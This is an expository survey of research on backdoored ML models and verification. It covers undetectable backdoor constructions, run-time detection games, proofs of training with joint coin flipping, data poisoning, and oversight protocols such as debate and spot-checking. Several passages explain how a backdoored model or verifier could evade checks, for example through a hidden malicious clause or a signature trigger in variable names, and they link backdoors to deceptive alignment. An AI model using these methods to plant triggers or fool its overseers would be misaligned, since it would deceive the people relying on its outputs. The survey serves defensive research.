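Christiano, Hilton and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety research group, studied a related problem at the same time. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024), the defender receives one input and has to decide whether it triggers a backdoor. They define success by a game over a class of functions F:

1. The attacker chooses a data distribution D and an original function f from F.
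2. Chance picks a trigger x\* from D.
3. The attacker chooses another function f\* from F that gives a different answer on x\* but differs from f on at most a fraction ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f\* with the trigger, each with probability one half, and must say which. It can read the function's full description.

The order of the steps matters because the attacker must not know the trigger when it chooses f. Suppose every function in F outputs 1 on exactly one input and 0 elsewhere. An attacker who knew the trigger in advance could choose an f that outputs 1 there, then backdoor it by moving the 1 to a random input. With or without the backdoor, the defender would see a function with a single 1 in a random place and an unrelated random input, so it could only guess whether the function was backdoored.

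| | Oblivious defence | The run-time game |
|---|---|---|
| Input to be judged | The attacker may choose it | Chance picks it |
| Data distribution | The attacker has no control over it | The attacker chooses it |
| Access to the model | Queries only | Full description |
| Defender's task | Give a clean answer | Say whether the answer has been changed |

If the defender has unlimited computing power, its best guaranteed chance of winning is 1 − Θ(dε), or one half if that is larger. Here d is the VC dimension of the class, which also governs how many examples learning requires, and Θ hides a constant factor. The defender can therefore win almost every time exactly when ε is much smaller than 1/d.

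The defender wins by predicting the model's answer on the given input from its answers on other inputs. The defender labels about 1/(5ε) random inputs with the model, uses them to make a prediction, and repeats this with fresh samples. It raises the alarm if most predictions disagree with the model's answer. Each sample has at most about a one in five chance of including an input on which f and f\* differ, so most samples contain only unaltered answers. With d = 1,000 and ε = one in a million, the defender provably wins at least about 98.5% of the time. If ε is as large as 1/d, the attacker can use d equally likely inputs on which every pattern of answers is possible, and change only the answer on the trigger, so that the changed function doesn't look unusual.

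This strategy can take exponential time. An efficient version exists for any class that an efficient algorithm can learn, but Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient defence exists for the class of all polynomial-size circuits. The proof assumes one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation. The attacker starts with an obfuscated circuit whose outputs look random to anyone without its secret key, then "punctures" the key, altering it so that it still works on every input except x\* and reveals nothing about the output there. The new circuit uses the punctured key and stores the wrong answer for x\*. The two circuits differ only on x\*, and after obfuscation an efficient defender can do no better than guess which one it has. Large neural networks can represent such circuits, so no efficient defence works for all large networks.

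For decision trees, there is a defence much faster than learning. A decision tree tests one bit of the input after another until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. If all inputs are equally likely, a leaf at depth k receives a fraction 2^−k of them. The defender only has to check the depth of the given input's leaf and raise the alarm if it is too deep.

Take trees with at most 1,000 leaves, and let ε = 2^−60. Suppose the trigger reaches depth k in the original tree and depth k\* in the backdoored one. The two trees disagree on every input that matches the trigger on the bits that lead to those leaves. These inputs make up at least a fraction 2^−(k + k\*) of all inputs, and that fraction can be at most ε, so k + k\* must be at least 60. But a random input reaches depth 30 or more in the original tree with probability at most 1,000/2^30, about one in a million. The trigger's leaf in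 the backdoored tree is therefore almost certainly deeper than 30. A defender that flags any input reaching depth 30 or more is wrong at most about once in a million times, and has to run the tree only once.

Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence because it examines how the model reached its answer. They hope to find others, but a simple extension to Boolean formulas fails. The extension looks for a gate that receives an unusual combination of inputs, but their colleague Thomas Read found a backdoored formula in which every gate receives every combination at least one time in eight.

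### Loan decisions and language

Every defence that uses a finished model without the trainer's help needs some restriction on the backdoor or the task. Smoothing needs a limit on the size of the change, and the mitigators need a known structure in the true answers. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues use an earlier result by Vitaly Feldman to show that, if D can be any distribution, querying a model gives no substantial advantage over training on random examples. Even with an honest model to query, the bank would have to do about as much work as training a new one. This result applies to mitigators that only query the model, and Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues suggest that reading the weights might allow more.

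Nobody has shown that good lending decisions follow either a low-degree polynomial or a function with large Fourier coefficients, and real applicants are not distributed uniformly over a convex region. The run-time game doesn't match the bank's situation either, because Snoogle could choose its triggers rather than have them drawn at random.

For language models, Alam and Saalmann list as an open question whether natural language is randomly self-reducible in any meaningful sense. A sum splits easily into two random sums, but nobody knows how to find out what a contract clause means by asking about random, unrelated texts. Rewording the question only produces similar questions, and a trainer could corrupt them all together, as it can with smoothing.

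Christiano and colleagues studied backdoors partly as a model of deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system behaves well in training and differently once it recognises that training is over. They point out that nobody picks the trigger at random in this case, so defences that depend on a random trigger may not work, but that the defender may have the full training record. In their circuit construction, a defender with the original key could easily detect the trigger by computing the right answer and comparing it with the stored one.

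## Whether a proof of training can exclude a planted backdoor

A proof of training shows that a model was trained with a specific architecture, algorithm, settings, data and random choices. If Snoogle controls any of these, it may be able to plant a backdoor and still give the bank a valid proof.

### Randomness that the trainer does not control

Write Train(D; r) for the model that the declared algorithm produces from data D and training randomness r. If the proof leaves the random choices to the trainer, it establishes only that

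there is some r for which M = Train(D; r),

where M is the delivered model. The random Fourier features backdoor makes this statement true, because, as Goldwasser and colleagues point out, the random number generator is the only thing that Snoogle has to tamper with.

To stop this, the proof has to cover a particular r that Snoogle did not choose. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest three ways to arrange that:

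- The verifier supplies the randomness as part of the input.
- The trainer proves that it sampled the randomness correctly.
- Several servers, at least one of them honest, generate the randomness together with a coin-flipping protocol.

If the bank supplies r, Snoogle can't plant a key in it, but the bank can, by drawing the hidden vectors from the pancake distribution and keeping the key. Snoogle wouldn't notice, because the 2022 theorem holds even against a tester who sees the random choices. This is harmless as long as only the bank relies on the model, but it matters if a regulator uses the same model to check the bank's lending, or if the bank sells the model to other lenders. The bank also has to trust the employee who generates r, who could keep a key and sell loan approvals just as Snoogle would have done.

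No efficient test can distinguish the pancake vectors from honest ones, so to show that it sampled correctly, Snoogle has to prove something about how it obtained them. One option is to derive the randomness from something already fixed. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) have the trainer compute a seed from the data set. A public generator expands the seed into the initial weights and the order of the data, and anyone who has the data can repeat the calculation. They designed this for a trainer that lies about which data produced a model. Such a trainer might start a fake training record from "random" weights chosen to be close to the final weights, and statistical tests of randomness are too loose to prevent this.

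Snoogle could still get a different seed by changing the data slightly. If 30 records each contain an address with two acceptable spellings, it can choose among 2^30 seeds, or about a billion. Taking the seed from a value that nobody can predict removes this choice. For training on a blockchain, *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) proposes taking the seed for the training batches from the previous block, so a trainer that has prepared a model in advance has to train it again. The bank could similarly have Snoogle commit to the data and then take the seed from the next public lottery draw.

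Joint coin flipping, which goes back to a 1981 protocol by Manuel Blum, needs no outside source. To produce one random digit, the parties do the following:

1. Snoogle picks a digit, say 7, and sends the bank a commitment to it.
2. The bank picks a digit, say 5, and sends it openly.
3. Snoogle opens its commitment, and both parties use the last digit of the sum, which is 2.

Snoogle had to pick its digit before it saw the bank's. If the bank's digit is uniformly random, so is the result, whatever Snoogle did. The bank can't steer the result either, because the commitment hides Snoogle's digit. With more than two parties, everyone commits before anyone opens, and a single honest party is enough to make the result random. A regulator that doesn't trust the bank could join as another party.

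Snoogle learns the result before the bank does, and it can refuse to open its commitment if the result is unfavorable. The bank has to treat a refusal as a failed run, because starting again would give Snoogle another chance at a favorable one.

Flipping coins takes little work compared with proving the training. A first layer with 10,000 inputs and 100 outputs has a million entries, so at 64 bits each the parties need 8 MB of random data. For much larger networks, they could flip coins for a short seed and expand it with a public generator.

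### The 2026 backdoor under joint coin flipping

In Bogdanov and colleagues' construction, honest and backdoored training differ only in how the trainer, Snoogle, generates the first layer, so joint coin flipping removes the only step where it cheats. Snoogle then receives an honestly generated matrix A and has to search for a key z, a vector of 1s and −1s that makes Az almost zero, instead of choosing z first and building A around it.

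Such a vector almost certainly exists if the tolerance is slightly above the minimum, but it is hard to find. With 10,000 inputs and 100 outputs, a planted key would make every entry of Az about 10^−28 or smaller. A random z gives entries of around 100. The best efficient algorithm that Bogdanov and colleagues cite for this problem reduces them to around 10, ignoring constants.

The theory supports this, because under the lattice assumption any efficient algorithm has only a negligible chance of finding a nonzero vector z of moderately sized whole numbers for which every entry of Az is below 1/m^ε, where m is the number of outputs and ε is any fixed positive number. Snoogle is now in the same position as a stranger who has the model but no key.

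The argument also holds if Snoogle cheats in the later layers. Suppose it finds two inputs that give nearly the same output. If the later layers can't shrink distances by more than a known factor, the first layer must already have brought the two inputs close together. Their difference is therefore the kind of vector that Snoogle can't find. To exclude strong collisions, the bank only has to check that the first layer is the agreed matrix and work out from the weights how much the later layers can shrink distances. Bogdanov and colleagues give a formula for this, which multiplies the smallest factor by which each layer's matrix can stretch a vector by a further factor for each activation function. With a common choice of activation function, the activation factor is 0.01 per layer, so the guarantee weakens quickly with depth. The guarantee also covers only colliding inputs, so the bank would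 still need the proof of training to exclude a signature check.

Fair coins do not make a model robust. Consider an honestly generated random Fourier features network with a million input coordinates and 10,000 hidden units. Anyone who has the weights can look for a vector v that satisfies

⟨gᵢ, v⟩ = 1/2 for every hidden unit i.

This system of 10,000 linear equations in a million unknowns is easy to solve. Adding a solution v to an application shifts the phase of every cosine by exactly half a turn, which flips the decision. The shortest solution has a length of about 0.05, compared with about 63 for the planted key. Coin flipping takes away Snoogle's private key, but anyone who can read the weights can still find v and use it to flip the bank's decisions.

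### Trying many seeds

If Snoogle can draw the randomness more than once, it can keep the draw it likes best. Let p be the chance that a single honest draw gives it a result it wants. With T draws, its chance of getting that result at least once is at most T × p.

For the 2026 backdoor, the trainer wants a matrix in which its search for a key succeeds. If the chance of that is 2^−80 per matrix, then trying 2^40 matrices, about a trillion, raises it to only 2^−40, which is less than one in a trillion. In general, no efficient trainer can try enough seeds to raise a negligible chance of success to a non-negligible one.

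But Snoogle could still achieve more modest goals by trying different seeds. Honest runs with different seeds often disagree about borderline applications. Suppose that 5% of honestly trained models would approve a particular customer. If Snoogle trains 100 models with different seeds, it has a 99.4% chance of finding one that does. If the decisions vary independently, finding a model that approves 20 such customers would take about 10^26 attempts on average, far too many to be feasible.

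To prevent even small gains of this kind, the bank should allow only one draw, after Snoogle has committed to the data and the recipe. But developers often train several versions of a model and keep the best. The parties could write that search into the recipe, so that the proof covers every version and the rule for choosing between them. Otherwise the bank has to count each version as another draw.

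### Data that the trainer chooses

A trainer that knows the random choices before it picks the data can steer the training. For example, suppose a model has a single weight w and predicts w × x. The weight starts at 2, the learning rate is 0.1, and Snoogle wants the weight to be 5 after one update. It adds a record with x = 1 and y = 32. The prediction is 2 and the error is −30, so the update adds 3 to the weight. Every step of the calculation is correct, so the proof is valid. If the weight had started at −1, the same record would have moved it to 2.3.

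Choi and colleagues therefore want the trainer to commit to the training data before it knows the initial weights. They also don't let the trainer choose the order of the records, because an attacker can manipulate training just by reordering clean records.

Ordinary poisoning doesn't require such precision. Suppose Snoogle supplies some of the loan records and marks every application for an amount ending in 37 as a good loan. The model may learn to approve such applications. Snoogle can still give the bank a valid proof of training for the poisoned model, because it committed to the data in advance and used fair coins and a standard recipe.

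Alam and Saalmann explain this as a general limit of cryptography. A protocol can turn a real adversary into an idealised one that has to follow the rules, but the idealised adversary keeps a few basic powers, such as choosing its own inputs and deciding when to abort. A refusal in the coin-flipping protocol is an abort, which the bank can handle by treating the run as failed. The bank has no equivalent response to a bad choice of data. Alam and Saalmann conclude that cryptography alone can't protect against poisoning.

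Papers on proofs about models often state this limit. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) excludes attacks in which the provider freely chooses or forges the committed data. It relies on external authentication, trusted sources or additional proofs to establish that the data is authentic. *ZKPROV* (2025) notes that earlier proofs of training don't guarantee that the data came from approved sources, and it proposes a proof of provenance that reveals neither the model nor the data.

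Provenance helps guard against Snoogle inventing records. It doesn't show that the records are harmless, because an approved source may unknowingly pass on poisoned ones. The bank could use only its own records, but applicants and brokers supplied much of the information in them.

Screening the training data is not a complete answer either. Balcells Obeso and colleagues showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026) that data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned. Clarke and colleagues found in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (November 2026) that adding clean data to poisoned data can create a hidden backdoor in small models.

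Even so, the proof makes the attacker's job harder. If the coins are fair and the recipe is sound, Snoogle has to plant its backdoor through the data, and the undetectability theorems don't cover backdoors planted that way. Poisoning also tends to leave statistical traces in the model. An inspector who can open the data commitment can examine the records as well as the weights, though no theorem guarantees or rules out that the inspector will find the poison.

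### Buying expertise

A bank that lacks only computing power can write the recipe, supply the data and take part in the coin flipping. Snoogle then only carries out the computation, and the proof shows it did so correctly. Goldwasser and colleagues had this case in mind when they proposed verified training as a remedy. They considered it much harder to protect a customer who also needs the provider's expertise, and left that problem for future work.

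A proof of training can miss a planted backdoor because the expert chooses what counts as honest training. Snoogle might recommend an architecture with a "document integrity module" that checks a digital signature and overrides the rest of the network when the signature is valid. The training recipe would list the module's verification key among dozens of other constants, and training would never change it. A proof that training followed the recipe would be valid, but the delivered model would have a signature backdoor. Limiting the recipe's length wouldn't help much, since a verification key can be as short as 32 bytes.

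A recipe can also name a starting model that Snoogle trained earlier, and that model then needs its own proof of training.

To catch a bad recipe, the bank has to judge whether each design choice has a good reason, which takes the expertise it wanted to buy. The bank could hire a second expert who isn't working with Snoogle to review the recipe. Reviewing a recipe is at least easier than inspecting a model, because a training program may be a few thousand lines long and written for people to read, whereas a network may have billions of weights that nobody can interpret one by one.

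Many customers can also avoid custom recipes. If the bank insists on a published architecture and a widely used training program, Snoogle has little left to choose except settings such as the learning rate, which it must fix before the coin flipping and so can't adapt to the random choices. Public data sets also let outsiders look for poisoned data. Proof systems can enforce such restrictions. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* ties the proof to a declared data policy, and *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* describes Confidential-PROFITT, a system that proves a decision tree was trained under fairness constraints while keeping the tree and the data secret. OpenAI Forum's *On Trust* (2024), a summary of a talk by Shafi Goldwasser, reports that she too favoured transparency and verification during training over audits afterwards.

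A standard recipe can still contain a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues mention Dual EC DRBG, a random number generator that became an official US standard and turned out to contain a backdoor. A bank that used such a generator to expand its jointly flipped seed would have to trust whoever chose the generator's constants.

Commitments also make the trainer accountable later. Suppose someone exploits a backdoor two years after delivery, and an investigator works out what the trigger looks like. The investigator can demand a proof of how many committed training records contained that trigger, and Snoogle can't delete or replace the records without breaking the commitment. Choi and colleagues assume that the trainer is a "covert adversary", which lies only if it expects not to be caught. Evidence that lasts for years should deter such a trainer.

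The deterrent depends on somebody noticing the backdoor, and one that changes a few loan decisions a year may never attract attention. If the poisoned records came from the public web, the commitment identifies the records but not the person who planted them, so Snoogle could claim, perhaps truthfully, to be a victim.

### The conditional guarantee

The protection that remains can be stated as a bound. Suppose that the following conditions hold:

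1. Snoogle commits to the data D and to a recipe that the bank has accepted before anyone draws r.
2. Each r is uniformly random, and Snoogle gets at most T draws, including any that it abandons.
3. The proof covers M = Train(D; r) for one of these draws, and Snoogle can get a false proof accepted, or cheat in the coin flipping, with probability at most s.
4. The bank uses exactly the model M.

Let p be the probability that an honest run with the same data and recipe produces a model with a backdoor that Snoogle can use, given everything it knows and the computing power it has. Then

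Pr[the bank accepts a model with a backdoor that Snoogle can use] ≤ T × p + s.

With T = 10, p = 10^−12 and s = 2^−100, the bound is about one in a hundred billion.

The cryptography controls T and s, but p depends on the data and the recipe. If Snoogle has poisoned the data or written a signature check into the recipe, p may be close to 1 and the bound is useless. The value of p also depends on what counts as a backdoor. In the random Fourier features network with 10,000 hidden units, Snoogle can flip any decision even after an honest run, but so can anyone else who has the weights. If a backdoor means an advantage over strangers, fair coins remove it in this network. For the networks that Bogdanov and colleagues study, the lattice assumption makes p negligible for strong collisions if the data and recipe meet their constraints. No comparable theorem exists for ordinary deep networks, in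 which training changes every layer.

A theorem that bounds p for networks people actually deploy, at least when the data are clean, would most strengthen the case for relying on such a proof. When the data are not clean, training methods that limit the influence of any small group of records would help, and Alam and Saalmann point to research on robust statistics as a start.

Experiments could test the rest. In one, attackers could control only a small share of the data and commit to it before the randomness is drawn, while defenders examine both the records and the weights. Another could measure how much a trainer gains by picking the best of 1,000 seeds. Finally, someone would have to produce a complete proof for a full-sized deep network, from jointly flipped coins to final weights, at a price a bank would pay.

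## Whether answers that depend on human judgement can be proved correct

If a model proved each answer correct, as self-proving models do, the bank would not have to rely on the model's training at all. But the verifier needs a definition of the correct answer, and for many tasks that people give to AI, the only definition is what competent people would judge to be correct. For example, a contract is sound if experienced lawyers would approve it, and there is no formula for when they would.

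### Judgement as an oracle

Theorists model the human judge as an oracle, a function O that a program can query but whose inner workings nobody can see. An oracle-aided computation is an ordinary program that queries O as it runs. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, use the example of a language model that writes a long legal contract. Suppose the user's program C splits the contract x into 1,000 passages, asks an expert O whether each one is correct, and outputs 1 if the expert approves them all. The claim that the contract is acceptable is then Cᴼ(x) = 1, where Cᴼ(x) is the program's output. This claim is precise even though nobody can write down O.

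Running this program takes 1,000 judgements. The verifier wants the prover, here the model that wrote the contract, to convince it with far fewer.

Classical interactive proofs don't provide proofs for answers that depend on human judgement. The sumcheck protocol, for example, needs a computation that the parties can express as a polynomial, and nobody has expressed a lawyer's opinion that way. A result "relativizes" if it still holds when every party can query the same oracle, whatever the oracle is. The theorem IP = PSPACE does not relativize. According to Chen and colleagues, the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute considers a result about interactive proofs relevant to AI safety only if it relativizes.

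### How one wrong judgement escapes

Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024) proved in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* that no protocol can verify all t-step computations that use a random oracle while making a number of queries that grows more slowly than t. A random oracle's answers are independent coin tosses, so knowing some of them reveals nothing about the rest. The result holds even if the parties exchange many messages and the verifier only has to resist efficient provers.

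Suppose the expert would reject exactly one of the contract's 1,000 passages. A dishonest prover follows the honest strategy but pretends that the expert approved that passage too. Its messages are then identical to those an honest prover would send for a flawless contract, so the verifier has to accept them unless it asks the expert about the bad passage. If it asks about 100 passages at random, it misses the bad one 90% of the time.

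A backdoored model could do exactly this, by writing 999 good passages and one clause that favours whoever holds the key.

Human opinions are not random, so the theorem does not rule out protocols that exploit some regularity in them. Getting around the theorem always requires assuming something about the provers, the computation or the oracle.

### Debate

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018 that two AI systems should defend opposing answers before a weaker judge, possibly a person. If Snoogle's model rates the contract acceptable, an opponent that disagrees has to point to a bad passage, and the expert reads only that passage, making one judgement instead of 1,000. In a longer computation, the debaters can narrow their disagreement to one step, much as a trainer and an auditor narrow a dispute to two checkpoints.

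Debate does relativize. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) summarises a later version in which the debaters run in polynomial time. Under suitable assumptions, this version needs a constant number of human judgements, however long the computation is.

According to Chen and colleagues, debate assumes that the two models have the right incentives to debate and equal ability, and that one of them is truthful. (Refereed learning also needs one honest prover.) Irving and his co-authors acknowledged that the assumption of truthfulness depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie.

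It may not be possible to prove such answers correct. One obstacle to doing so through debate is the obfuscated arguments problem, in which a dishonest debater presents an argument whose flaw is very hard to find. The argument might have 10,000 plausible steps, one of them wrong. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is false but be unable to show the judge which step fails. Experiments have also been less impressive than the theory. Hammond and Adam-Day describe a 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues in which judges did better with two debaters than with a single model arguing its case, but gained relatively little over judging without help.

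If Snoogle trained both debaters, they could both avoid mentioning the planted clause. The bank would therefore need an opponent that is about as capable as Snoogle's model but comes from another source. That opponent wouldn't have to know about the backdoor or find its key, because it could read the harmful clause in the contract.

### Spot-checking a robust result

Chen and colleagues remove the need for the opponent by restricting the computation. They call a computation ε-robust if changing at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers never changes its output. They consider this a natural requirement for human judgement, because people make mistakes, and a result that one mistake could overturn doesn't mean much.

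Suppose that the program for judging contracts is robust with ε = 5%. Their simplest protocol then works as follows:

1. The prover runs the program and lists every question it asks, with the expert's answer to each.
2. It commits to the list with a Merkle tree.
3. It gives a short cryptographic argument that it knows a list matching the commitment, and that the program, given those answers, would ask those questions and accept.
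4. The verifier picks 2/ε positions at random, which is 40 here. The prover opens them, and the expert answers the same 40 questions.
5. The verifier accepts if the cryptographic argument holds and all 40 answers agree.

Step 3 prevents the prover from replacing a question about a bad passage with an easier one. If the contract is unacceptable, robustness implies that any list leading to acceptance has wrong answers in more than 5% of its entries. Each sampled entry therefore exposes the prover with probability above 5%, and all 40 miss with probability at most

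(1 − 0.05)^40 ≈ 0.13.

The number of judgements is of order 1/ε, or 20, and the protocol's constant doubles it. It does not depend on the length of the contract. More samples reduce the risk further:

| Robustness ε | Judgements in the protocol (2/ε) | Judgements for a one-in-a-million chance of missing |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40 | 270 |
| 1% | 200 | 1,375 |
| 0.1% | 2,000 | 13,809 |

Chen and colleagues also give a version without cryptographic assumptions. It needs more judgements if later questions depend on earlier answers, and the verifier's computing time grows with the size of the program.

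The theory lets the prover query the oracle without limit. In practice, the model would have to predict the expert's answers, because the user wants to avoid asking the expert 1,000 questions. If an honest model predicts each answer correctly 98% of the time, all 40 predictions match the expert's answers with probability 0.98^40, or about 45%. The protocol would reject more than half of honest proofs unless the verifier tolerated a few mismatches.

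### What robustness leaves out

The program that accepts only if the expert approves every passage is not 5%-robust, because changing one answer in 1,000 can reverse its result. For the program to be robust, ε would have to be below 0.1%, and the table shows that spot-checking would then take more judgements than reading the whole contract.

Chen and colleagues suggest that redundancy could make many tasks robust, for example by asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer. This helps against scattered mistakes but not against a lie about one passage. Suppose 15 experts judge each of 1,000 passages, giving 15,000 answers. To hide one bad passage, the prover has to falsify 8 of the 15 answers about it, or about 0.05% of all the answers. Finding a falsified answer by spot-checking takes thousands of judgements, and asking more experts barely changes the fraction. Chen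 and colleagues leave open how to turn their suggestion into a theory.

A program that accepts when the expert approves at least 90% of passages fits the theory better. If the expert would approve only 80%, lying about 5% of the answers can't raise the approval rate to 90%. But a contract with one malicious clause in 1,000 passages has an approval rate of 99.9%. The contract does pass the 90% test, so a sound protocol can accept it, just as PAC verification can accept a backdoored classifier.

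The method suits questions whose answers depend a little on each of many judgements, such as whether a long report is generally reliable. The task must also involve far more than 1/ε judgements. If the bank's lending policy calls for only ten judgements on each application, its staff can make all ten themselves.

### One query to a low-degree oracle

For oracles with enough mathematical structure, a single query is enough and the computation doesn't have to be robust. Chen and colleagues assume the oracle is a low-degree polynomial over a large finite field, such as the integers modulo a large prime.

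Suppose that O(z) = z² and that the program asks about 2 and then 5. The prover encodes the questions in a polynomial G with G(1) = 2 and G(2) = 5, namely G(i) = 3i − 1. The answers then follow the polynomial

F(i) = O(G(i)) = 9i² − 6i + 1,

which gives 4 and 25. The prover commits to G and F and proves that the program accepts with these questions and answers. The verifier picks a random point, say 10, and the prover reveals G(10) = 29 and F(10) = 841. One query confirms that O(29) = 841.

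To claim that the second answer is 26, a prover has to commit to a different polynomial, such as 10i² − 8i + 2. This polynomial equals 922 at 10, so the verifier rejects. As in the sumcheck protocol, two different polynomials almost never agree at a random point of a large field. Since every false answer changes the whole polynomial, the method would catch even a single bad clause.

Human judgement doesn't fit this model. The random point usually corresponds to no question that the program asked, and a lawyer, for example, can't give an opinion on a point between two clauses. A database can be extended to a low-degree polynomial, but the value at a random point generally depends on every entry, so someone the verifier trusts has to compute it. Chen and colleagues present the result as a first step towards oracles that a simple machine learning model could learn.

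### Rewinding the model and signing the judgements

Two papers from October 2026 change other parts of the arrangement. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) relies on the ability of a user who runs the model to save and restore its state. Once the model has fixed its list of answers, the verifier saves a snapshot, asks about one entry, restores the snapshot, and asks about another. The model has no memory of the earlier question, so it can't adapt its answers, and the verifier doesn't need a cryptographic commitment. The guarantee holds even against a prover with unlimited computing power, but it fails if the model can store notes somewhere that the verifier doesn't rewind. The bank could use this method with weights that Snoogle delivered, but not with a model on Snoogle's servers.

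Guan and colleagues tested the protocol on handwritten digits. Their oracle is a classifier that takes only six pixels of an image and outputs whether they suggest a given digit. It picks the right digit for 59.4% of random six-pixel views. The program takes a majority vote over many such views. With up to 67 million views, the verifier needed a median of 74 to 80 queries for an error probability of 2^−40. For the largest programs, the prover took about 60 times as long as running the program directly.

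The experiment's conditions were favourable, since the researchers had chosen 50 images on which the smallest version of the program was robust to at least 12.5% wrong answers, and the median robustness was 30% to 32%. They also point out that for a plain majority vote, the verifier could sample about as many views itself, without a prover. The protocol becomes necessary when later questions depend on earlier answers, which the experiment did not test.

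In *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026), the expert signs every judgement together with the question. The prover collects the signed answers and proves that the program accepts when given them. The prover can't forge an approval for the malicious clause, so the method needs neither robustness nor an honest opponent, but the verifier has to trust the signer. Someone also has to make all 1,000 judgements once, so the proof saves work for those who check the contract later, such as a regulator or the other party.

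Signatures also make privacy possible. Chiesa and colleagues prove that without them, some oracle-aided computations have no zero-knowledge proof. In one of their examples, a company claims that a secret molecule passes certain laboratory tests. A partner who wants to repeat even one test needs a sample, which reveals the molecule.

### When the verifier is a person

In these protocols the expert's answers define what is correct, and a computer carries out the checks without error. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, study the case where a person does the checking and sometimes makes mistakes. The claim stays fixed while the person challenges the model on one detail after another. Each passed check adds evidence, and the person accepts the claim once the total reaches a threshold set in advance. The person rejects it if any check fails or the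 rounds run out first.

Their theorems need two numbers for each round: how often a false claim can pass the check, whatever the model does, and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. Suppose a correctly executed check passes a false claim at most half the time, as Freivalds' does, and the person slips 2% of the time. A false claim then passes one round with probability at most 0.52. With an honest model that answers every question adequately, the bounds are:

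| Checks | False claim accepted | True claim accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | At most 52% | At least 98% |
| 5 | At most 3.8% | At least 90% |
| 20 | At most 0.0002% | At least 67% |

More checks protect against a dishonest model but give the person more chances to reject a true claim by mistake. Zhang and colleagues also account for attention and fatigue. In an example with assumed levels of mental effort, five random checks of a matrix product met the targets for both kinds of error, while multiplying the matrices by hand with the same total effort did not.

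The hard part is finding checks with a known chance of exposing a false claim. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a conference schedule that must meet J requirements about speakers and rooms. If the schedule breaks any of them, checking one at random will reveal this with probability at least 1/J. If it breaks one of 1,000 requirements, the organiser needs about 3,000 random checks for a 95% chance of finding the problem, so checking all 1,000 in order is quicker. For a question like "Is this clause fair?", nobody knows how to derive such a probability.

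Evidence from human judges is also mixed. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments from 2020 in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. They flagged some invalid arguments, but their opinions on single steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable. In a 2024 study of fact-checking, explanations from a language model helped people work faster but led them to accept convincing wrong answers.

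In the paper's simulations, one language model acted as the prover and another as the verifier, with no human participants. They were tested on GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam, two sets of very hard questions. The answers that the verifier accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not for others. When the researchers told the prover to defend wrong answers, the verifier rejected most of them, but this result covers only the strategies the prover used. Model judges also tend to favour answers for their length, position or authorship, and a dishonest prover could exploit these biases.

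### When the verifier is a trained model

Hammond and Adam-Day study systems in which neural networks act as both prover and verifier. Their main example is code whose specification is partly in ordinary language and relies on general knowledge, which makes formal verification impractical. A powerful prover answers questions about the code, and a weaker verifier learns from labelled examples which questions to ask and when to accept.

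This approach grew out of prover–verifier games, which Anil and colleagues introduced in 2021. In the original game, the prover sends one message and the verifier decides. The two networks are trained with partly conflicting goals, in the hope that they reach an equilibrium that forms a sound proof system. Hammond and Adam-Day prove that, for some problems, reaching the equilibrium is neither necessary nor sufficient for a valid proof. Their own protocols allow more rounds, and some add a second prover so that the verifier can cross-check answers.

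Hammond and Adam-Day distinguish two goals for training the verifier. Minimising its average error makes it usually right about new code, although a prover may still fool it with particular faulty programs. Minimising its worst-case error aims for a verifier that no code is likely to fool. Safety requires the second goal, but developers can measure the worst case only among the training examples, which are unlikely to include a backdoor's trigger. In a 2024 experiment by Kirchner and colleagues, which Hammond and Adam-Day describe, the verifier became more robust to attacks during training, but the experiment doesn't bound the verifier's error on attacks nobody tried.

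Hammond and Adam-Day assume that the verifier is trustworthy. But if Snoogle supplies both the prover and verifier networks, it can build in a signature check so that the verifier accepts any code carrying a valid signature from Snoogle. The prover can then write faulty code and hide the signature in the variable names. By the 2022 theorem, no efficient test that only queries the verifier will find this backdoor. The bank again has to inspect a finished model for a backdoor. This may be worse than the loan classifier case, because the prover writes part of the verifier's input and can supply the trigger itself.

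The same problem arises if a model from Snoogle replaces the expert in Chen and colleagues' protocol. Robustness allows for a small fraction of false answers in the prover's list, but the expert's own answers must be right. A backdoored model that recognised a trigger in the contract could confirm all 40 sampled answers.

The bank could train the verifier itself on its own labelled examples, as long as it did not start from a base model that Snoogle trained. This may be practical because the verifier can be much weaker than the prover. If the bank still had to outsource the training, a proof of training with jointly flipped coins would take less computation for a small network than for a large one. These precautions would keep Snoogle's key out of the verifier, but an honestly trained verifier can still make mistakes that a stronger prover learns to exploit, and no theorem yet limits how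 often that happens.
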